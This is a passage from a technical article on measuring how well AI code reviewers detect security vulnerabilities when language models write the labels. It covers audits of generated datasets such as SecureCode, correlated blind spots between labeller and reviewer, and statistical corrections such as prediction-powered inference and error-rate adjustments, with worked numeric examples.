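| TitanVul and 2,500 generated flaws | – | 87.4% |

The drop for BigVul is consistent with label audits of that dataset. The model trained on TitanVul did better than the one trained on all seven datasets, which suggests that filtering by language models removed more harmful examples than useful ones. Oddly, the TitanVul model did much better on BenchVul than on held-out TitanVul data. Li, Bui and colleagues interpret this as good generalisation, but BenchVul's clean, self-contained examples may be easier.

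The last row is harder to interpret, because the same generator wrote the additional training data and part of the test. For hard-coded passwords and keys, accuracy rose from 60% to 83%. Only 21 real examples existed, so at least 29 of the 50 vulnerable functions in that part of BenchVul must come from the generator. The model may have learned to recognise hard-coded passwords in general, or only the way Claude writes them. Scoring BenchVul's real and generated functions separately would help to settle this.

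### What an audit of SecureCode found

Thornton's SecureCode dataset shows what can go wrong even after extensive checking by language models. It is used to train code models to write secure software. Each example is a conversation in which a developer asks for a feature and gets a vulnerable version, an explanation of the attack and a secure version. Language models wrote the 2,185 examples in the first unified release. According to the February 2026 paper, every example was based on a documented incident.

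Seven AI reviewers with different specialities produced over 10,500 assessments of the 750 examples about AI systems. One reviewer, the "Grounding Auditor", was responsible for the accuracy of the references. The average quality score was 93.8 out of 100. An automatic check confirmed that every CVE ID in the 1,435 examples about web security had the right format, but not that each ID referred to the right vulnerability.

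The dataset's publisher later audited it and reported the results in *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed*. AI agents again did much of the checking, but this time they had instructions to refute each claim, and references were compared with public sources. The publisher also verified some CVE IDs by hand.

| What the audit checked | What it found |
|---|---|
| 1,379 references to CVEs and incidents in the web examples | 802 wrong CVE IDs |
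| Incident descriptions in 747 AI examples | 613 with invented details, such as exact costs or numbers of stolen records |
| Code in 1,412 web examples | 25 defective examples, including seven whose "secure" version was still vulnerable |
| Code in 750 AI examples | Three defective examples |
| Overlap between training and test data | 11.6% of the test set |

The code was far more reliable than the incident descriptions attached to it, because a model can make a vulnerability label true by writing the flaw into the function, but describing a past incident doesn't mean it happened. The invented details were in a separate data field, so they didn't directly affect the programming lessons.

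The defects in the "secure" code are rarer but more harmful. One example was supposed to remove passwords and keys from training data by measuring how random each piece of text was. The function that measured randomness always returned zero, so the code never removed anything. A model trained on this example would learn to write a protection that does nothing. The publisher removed the defective examples and retrained the models built on the dataset.

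The 28 defective examples are about 1.3% of those checked, which is low compared with the error rates in many mined datasets. But the audit doesn't estimate how many defects the agents missed. If the agents miss the same weaknesses as the models that wrote the code, examples with those weaknesses are still in the dataset, labeled "secure".

### Wrong labels and missing kinds

A wrong label and a kind of flaw that is absent from the dataset need different checks. If a labeller overlooks a missing permission check in real code, the change stays in the dataset labelled "safe", and a reviewer can correct the label later. If a generator never produces that kind of flaw, the dataset has no example of it to review.

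Suppose a model plants 200 flaws, none of them a missing permission check, and a reviewer that can't recognise missing permission checks finds 180 of the 200. Its measured recall is 90%. In a real project where 40 of 200 flaws are missing permission checks, the same reviewer would find 90% of the other 160, or 144, for a true recall of 72%. Checking the labels in the planted set wouldn't reveal this 18-point overestimate, because every label could be correct.

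A list of flaws from outside the generator reduces this risk. BenchVul has the same number of examples for each of the 25 types on a public list. SeCodePLT started from 50 common types, kept those with recent CVEs and merged similar ones. But in the benchmark by Pushkar and colleagues, the model itself chose from the list, so a type that it rarely rates as plausible will rarely appear.

Even with a complete list of flaw types, generated examples leave gaps within each type. A generator asked for missing permission checks may write many web pages that don't check who is logged in, but never a service that relies on a check another service doesn't perform. The second flaw doesn't fit into a single function, and BenchVul's examples contain only single functions. The flaws that all three models missed at Airbnb also included attacks across several services, which the company knew about only because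 people had found them in its own systems.

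## Checking model-written labels against a human-labelled sample

A team can have people label a small random sample of the same code changes, then use the gap between their labels and the model's to estimate how far the model-written labels distort the full score. This can reveal even flaws that every model missed.

### The difference estimator

For each change, let m be 1 if the reviewer's verdict matches the model's label and 0 if it doesn't. Let h be the same for the human label. The reviewer's estimated accuracy is

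average of m over all changes + average of (h − m) over the random sample

If the labeller and the reviewer make the same 80 mistakes in the earlier set of 1,000 changes, the reviewer matches every model-written label, so the first average is 100%. In a random sample of 100 changes, people will find eight, on average, where both models are wrong. The second average is then −8 points, and the estimate is 92%, which is the true accuracy.

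The estimator is unbiased because the average gap across random samples equals the gap in the full set. Adding that gap to m gives h, so the model's errors cancel out no matter how many of them the reviewer shares. This requires a random sample and correct human labels. A single sample might contain five or eleven of these mistakes instead of eight, so the estimate needs a confidence interval.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method (PPI) for computing valid intervals without any assumptions about the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of a score like this one as the variance of m divided by the number of model labels, plus the variance of h − m divided by the number of human labels. Model labels are cheap to produce in large numbers,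 so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample.

*PPI++* (2023) points out that the plain version can be less precise than the human labels alone. In the 1,000-change example with independent errors, the variance of h − m is 0.0764, while that of h is 0.0736. PPI++ therefore gives the model labels an adjustable weight, which would be about 0.49 here. If the model labels are useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

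Recall is the share of changes that are both vulnerable and flagged by the reviewer, divided by the share that are vulnerable. Dividing an estimate of the first share by an estimate of the second gives an estimate of recall, with a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

### Corrections that use only error rates

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, uses only the labeller's error rates. A labeller that catches 80% of vulnerable changes and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones will mark this share as vulnerable:

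marked share = 0.80 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

The true share is (marked share − 0.05) / 0.75, so if the labeller marks 20% of changes as vulnerable, the true share is also 20%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this method for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). It can be used even if the human-labelled sample contains a different share of correct answers than the test, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. The difference estimator would be biased under those conditions. But a team that can draw its sample from the test itself doesn't need this advantage, and Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI has a smaller variance in large samples.

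The same formula can correct recall if the labeller's error rates are the same for changes the reviewer flags and changes it doesn't. Shared errors violate this assumption. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 changes, where the reviewer flags 200 changes and its true recall is 80%.

| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged changes marked "vulnerable" in the key | 130 | 165 | 200 |
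| Flagged changes marked "safe" in the key | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Recall against the key | 65% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Recall corrected by error rates | 80% | 103% | 127% |
| Recall from difference estimates (large sample) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle column, for example, the correction estimates (0.95 × 165 − 0.05 × 35) / 0.75 = 207 correct finds, although only 200 changes are vulnerable. The formula assumes that the key's errors lowered the reviewer's score, but they raised it. The team can at least tell that a recall above 100% is wrong. With a correlation of 0.2, the formula would turn a measured recall of 72% into a plausible 89%, which is nine points too high.

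The remedy is to measure how often the key accepts the tested reviewer's correct verdicts and how often it rejects the reviewer's wrong ones. The correction then works for accuracy even if the key and the reviewer share errors. If their errors are identical, the key accepts every verdict, right or wrong, and the formula becomes 0/0, which is appropriate because such a key contains no information about the reviewer's accuracy.

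Error rates measured on one reviewer may not hold for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++, which used human labels for each model's answers, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too high, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) just missed the true value.

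Small mistakes in the rates also matter more when the thing being counted is rare, as flaws usually are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly accepted 3.2% of other pairs. With these rates, the formula leaves a raw match rate of 20% unchanged but lowers a raw rate of 6% to 3.3%. If the judge actually accepted 5% of other pairs, the correct figure for that 6% would be 1.2%.

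### How many human labels a model can replace

Let ρ be the correlation between h and m. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can use model labels to make a random human sample worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times its size, even with unlimited model labels.

Their main theorem covers a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it tests. Then ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. A team with 300 human labels can therefore get at most the precision of 600.

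When the labeller and the reviewer disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong. If the labeller makes at least as many mistakes overall as the reviewer, it is at least as likely to be the one that is wrong, so a disagreement is weak evidence that the reviewer made a mistake.

In the 1,000-change example, both models are 92% accurate, so the theorem applies. If their errors are independent, 300 human labels combined with the model labels are as informative as about 490 human labels alone. That number falls to about 365 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 300 if they are identical. Shared errors make the model labels less useful, but they don't bias the difference estimator.

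Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor on real tests. On the knowledge test MMLU, it stayed below two except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a chat test, it never reached two. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but not above two for a model stronger than the judge.

The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the tested model, adding its labels can make the human-labelled sample as useful as one up to eight times as large. A judge labelling vulnerabilities may be this accurate when it has the vulnerability report and the fix.

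*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that the evidence a judge sees can matter more than the choice of judge. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, checked whether claims matched source texts. Their balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the sources, where 50% is chance, and 78% to 80% with them. A team that wants to use fewer human labels should therefore probably give its labeller better evidence before paying for a more capable labeller.

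Later results also show that the saving in human labels depends on the task. Lee and colleagues tested whether error-rate correction with unlimited model labels did better than using the same number of human labels alone. It did not for any of seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but it did for GPT-4.1 mini on another test, AlpacaEval.

### Testing against a limit, and bounding the judge

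Often a team needs to know only whether a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. People label a small sample of the tested model's answers to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates. The test uses these rates to convert the limit into the share of answers the judge should flag at that failure rate, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in both the human-labelled and judge-labelled samples.

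Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%, and the team has 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable answers, and 25 of the 100 human-labelled answers are failures. If the true failure rate were 25%, the judge should flag 0.90 × 25% + 0.10 × 75% = 30% of answers. The margin is about five points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. With the 100 human labels alone, the observed failure rate would have to be below 18%, so adding the 10,000 judge labels raises the passing threshold by only about one point. If the team knew the judge's rates exactly, the model could pass with a failure rate of up to 24%.

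In tests on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chat answers, the method kept the risk of passing a bad model close to the intended 5%, but PPI usually passed more of the good models. Feng, Shen and colleagues defend their method because it shows how good the judge is. The method assumes that both samples come from the same source and that the human labels are correct. It also relies on a normal approximation, which may be inaccurate when failures are rare, so they suggest using exact Clopper–Pearson bounds then.

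In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of a small human-labelled sample by ruling out implausible error rates for the judge. Their method finds the failure rate and the judge's true and false positive rates that together best explain all the labels. It restricts the judge's two rates to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels, so the allowed ranges narrow as the sample grows.

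This reduces random error but adds some bias. Shen and colleagues prove that if a team fixes the judge's rates at wrong values, collecting more data does not remove the resulting bias. When only 5% of answers are failures, an error in the false positive rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the true positive rate.

In the experiments, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that estimates the rates separately for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, mostly when human labels were scarce. The theory doesn't cover using the same human labels for both the ranges and the final estimate. For a safety evaluation, where the main worry is a score that is too high, a 9% reduction in error hardly justifies giving up an unbiased estimate.

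### How many changes to check

If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen labels include no mistakes is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate compatible with a sample with no mistakes at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n.

| Labels checked, no errors found | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
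| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the 25 agreed verdicts that SecPRBench's builders checked. Finding one error in 300 labels, instead of none, raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1.0% to 1.6%.

Measuring recall takes more work. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within five points, a team needs about 250 vulnerable changes. If one change in five is vulnerable, a random sample of 1,250 changes contains that many. If only one in a hundred is, the team needs a sample of 25,000.

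### Why the agreed items need checking

Checking only the changes on which the labeller and the reviewer disagree can make the score less accurate. In the 1,000-change example with a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 70 changes. If people check all 70 and correct the key, it is still wrong on the 24 flaws that both models missed and the 21 safe changes that both flagged. Measured recall rises from 82.5% to 92%, although true recall is 80%, because the check corrects the errors that had lowered the reviewer's score but not those that had raised it.

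The team therefore also has to sample from the 165 changes that both models flagged and the 765 that neither flagged. About 3% of the 765 contain a flaw, so checking 100 of them would find about three. Each flaw found would stand for 7.65 flaws in the full group, so the recall estimate would be imprecise. If the team checks 300 of the 765 and every change outside that group, it can estimate recall to within about five percentage points.

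Even a low rate of missed flaws in a large set of changes can greatly reduce a reviewer's true recall. Suppose every model calls 100,000 changes safe, and the test contains 500 known flaws, of which the reviewer finds 450, for a measured recall of 90%. If people check 300 of the "safe" changes and find no flaws, up to 1% of the 100,000, or 1,000 changes, may still be vulnerable. The reviewer's true recall could then be as low as 30%. Checking 3,000 changes and finding no flaws would raise this lower limit to 75%.

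Reviewers can save work by checking more of the changes that the models are unsure about. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) develop active testing methods, which choose the items that people label. However, focusing on uncertain cases can overlook flaws that all the models miss with high confidence.

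Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. Their reference method divides the items into ten groups by automatic score, samples each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels, weighting each group by its size. In their main tests, adding the best simple score-based correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Unequal sampling helped more in some cases, but increased the error when the automatic scores indicated high confidence and the human labels still varied.

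For code, it is safer to look for the rare flaws using information that doesn't come from the models. A team could check more of the changes that affect login, permissions or the handling of network data, as long as every change keeps some chance of selection. It must then weight the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection. In the 1,000-change example, about 13% of the verdicts are wrong where both models flag a change and 3% where neither does. Equal samples from the two groups would suggest an error rate of 8%, while the true rate across both is just under 5%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used an evenly spread sample like this to check its judges, and warns that the results don't give average agreement over the whole benchmark. Its experts also didn't see the judges' labels, which is a sensible way to keep people from simply following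 the model.

### When people make mistakes too

Human labels on vulnerabilities are far from perfect, as the disagreements between earlier label audits show. The difference estimator corrects a score to match the one human labels would give, so mistakes that people share with the models remain. Dorner and colleagues' limit also applies to people who are less accurate than the reviewer, so a quick reading by a non-specialist may add little when the reviewer is very good.

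A human-labelled sample can expose a blind spot that the models share, even if people miss some flaws, as long as people make different mistakes from the models. Suppose the labelling model and the reviewing model both find 160 of 200 flaws and overlook the other 40, which are all missing permission checks. People find the same 160 and 30 of the 40. The labelling model's measured recall is 100% against the reviewing model's labels but 84% against the human labels, which is close to the true 80%. If people had overlooked all 40 too, measured recall would still be 100%.

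*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly found that correcting for a judge's preference for long answers improved the ranking of answers when the human reference didn't share that preference and made it worse when the reference did. In one set of summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with the human scores. Comparing the judge with people can't show whether a preference they share is a bias or a sound judgement.

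Adding a different kind of evidence helps more than adding another reader with the same training. Expert reading and program runs, for example, tend to miss different flaws. Suppose experts find 30 flaws in a sample, program runs reveal 24, and 18 of these are found by both methods. If the two methods miss flaws independently, the sample contains about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 flaws, four more than the 36 found in total. If some flaws are hard to find by either method, the true number is probably higher.

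Vulnerabilities disclosed after the test was built offer another check, because they reveal flaws that everyone involved may have missed. A team can keep the reviewer's original answers and rescore them as new reports arrive. Those reports can take years to appear, as the Linux data of Tran and colleagues showed. If the people who found the new flaws used the same models, the reports will tend to miss the same flaws.
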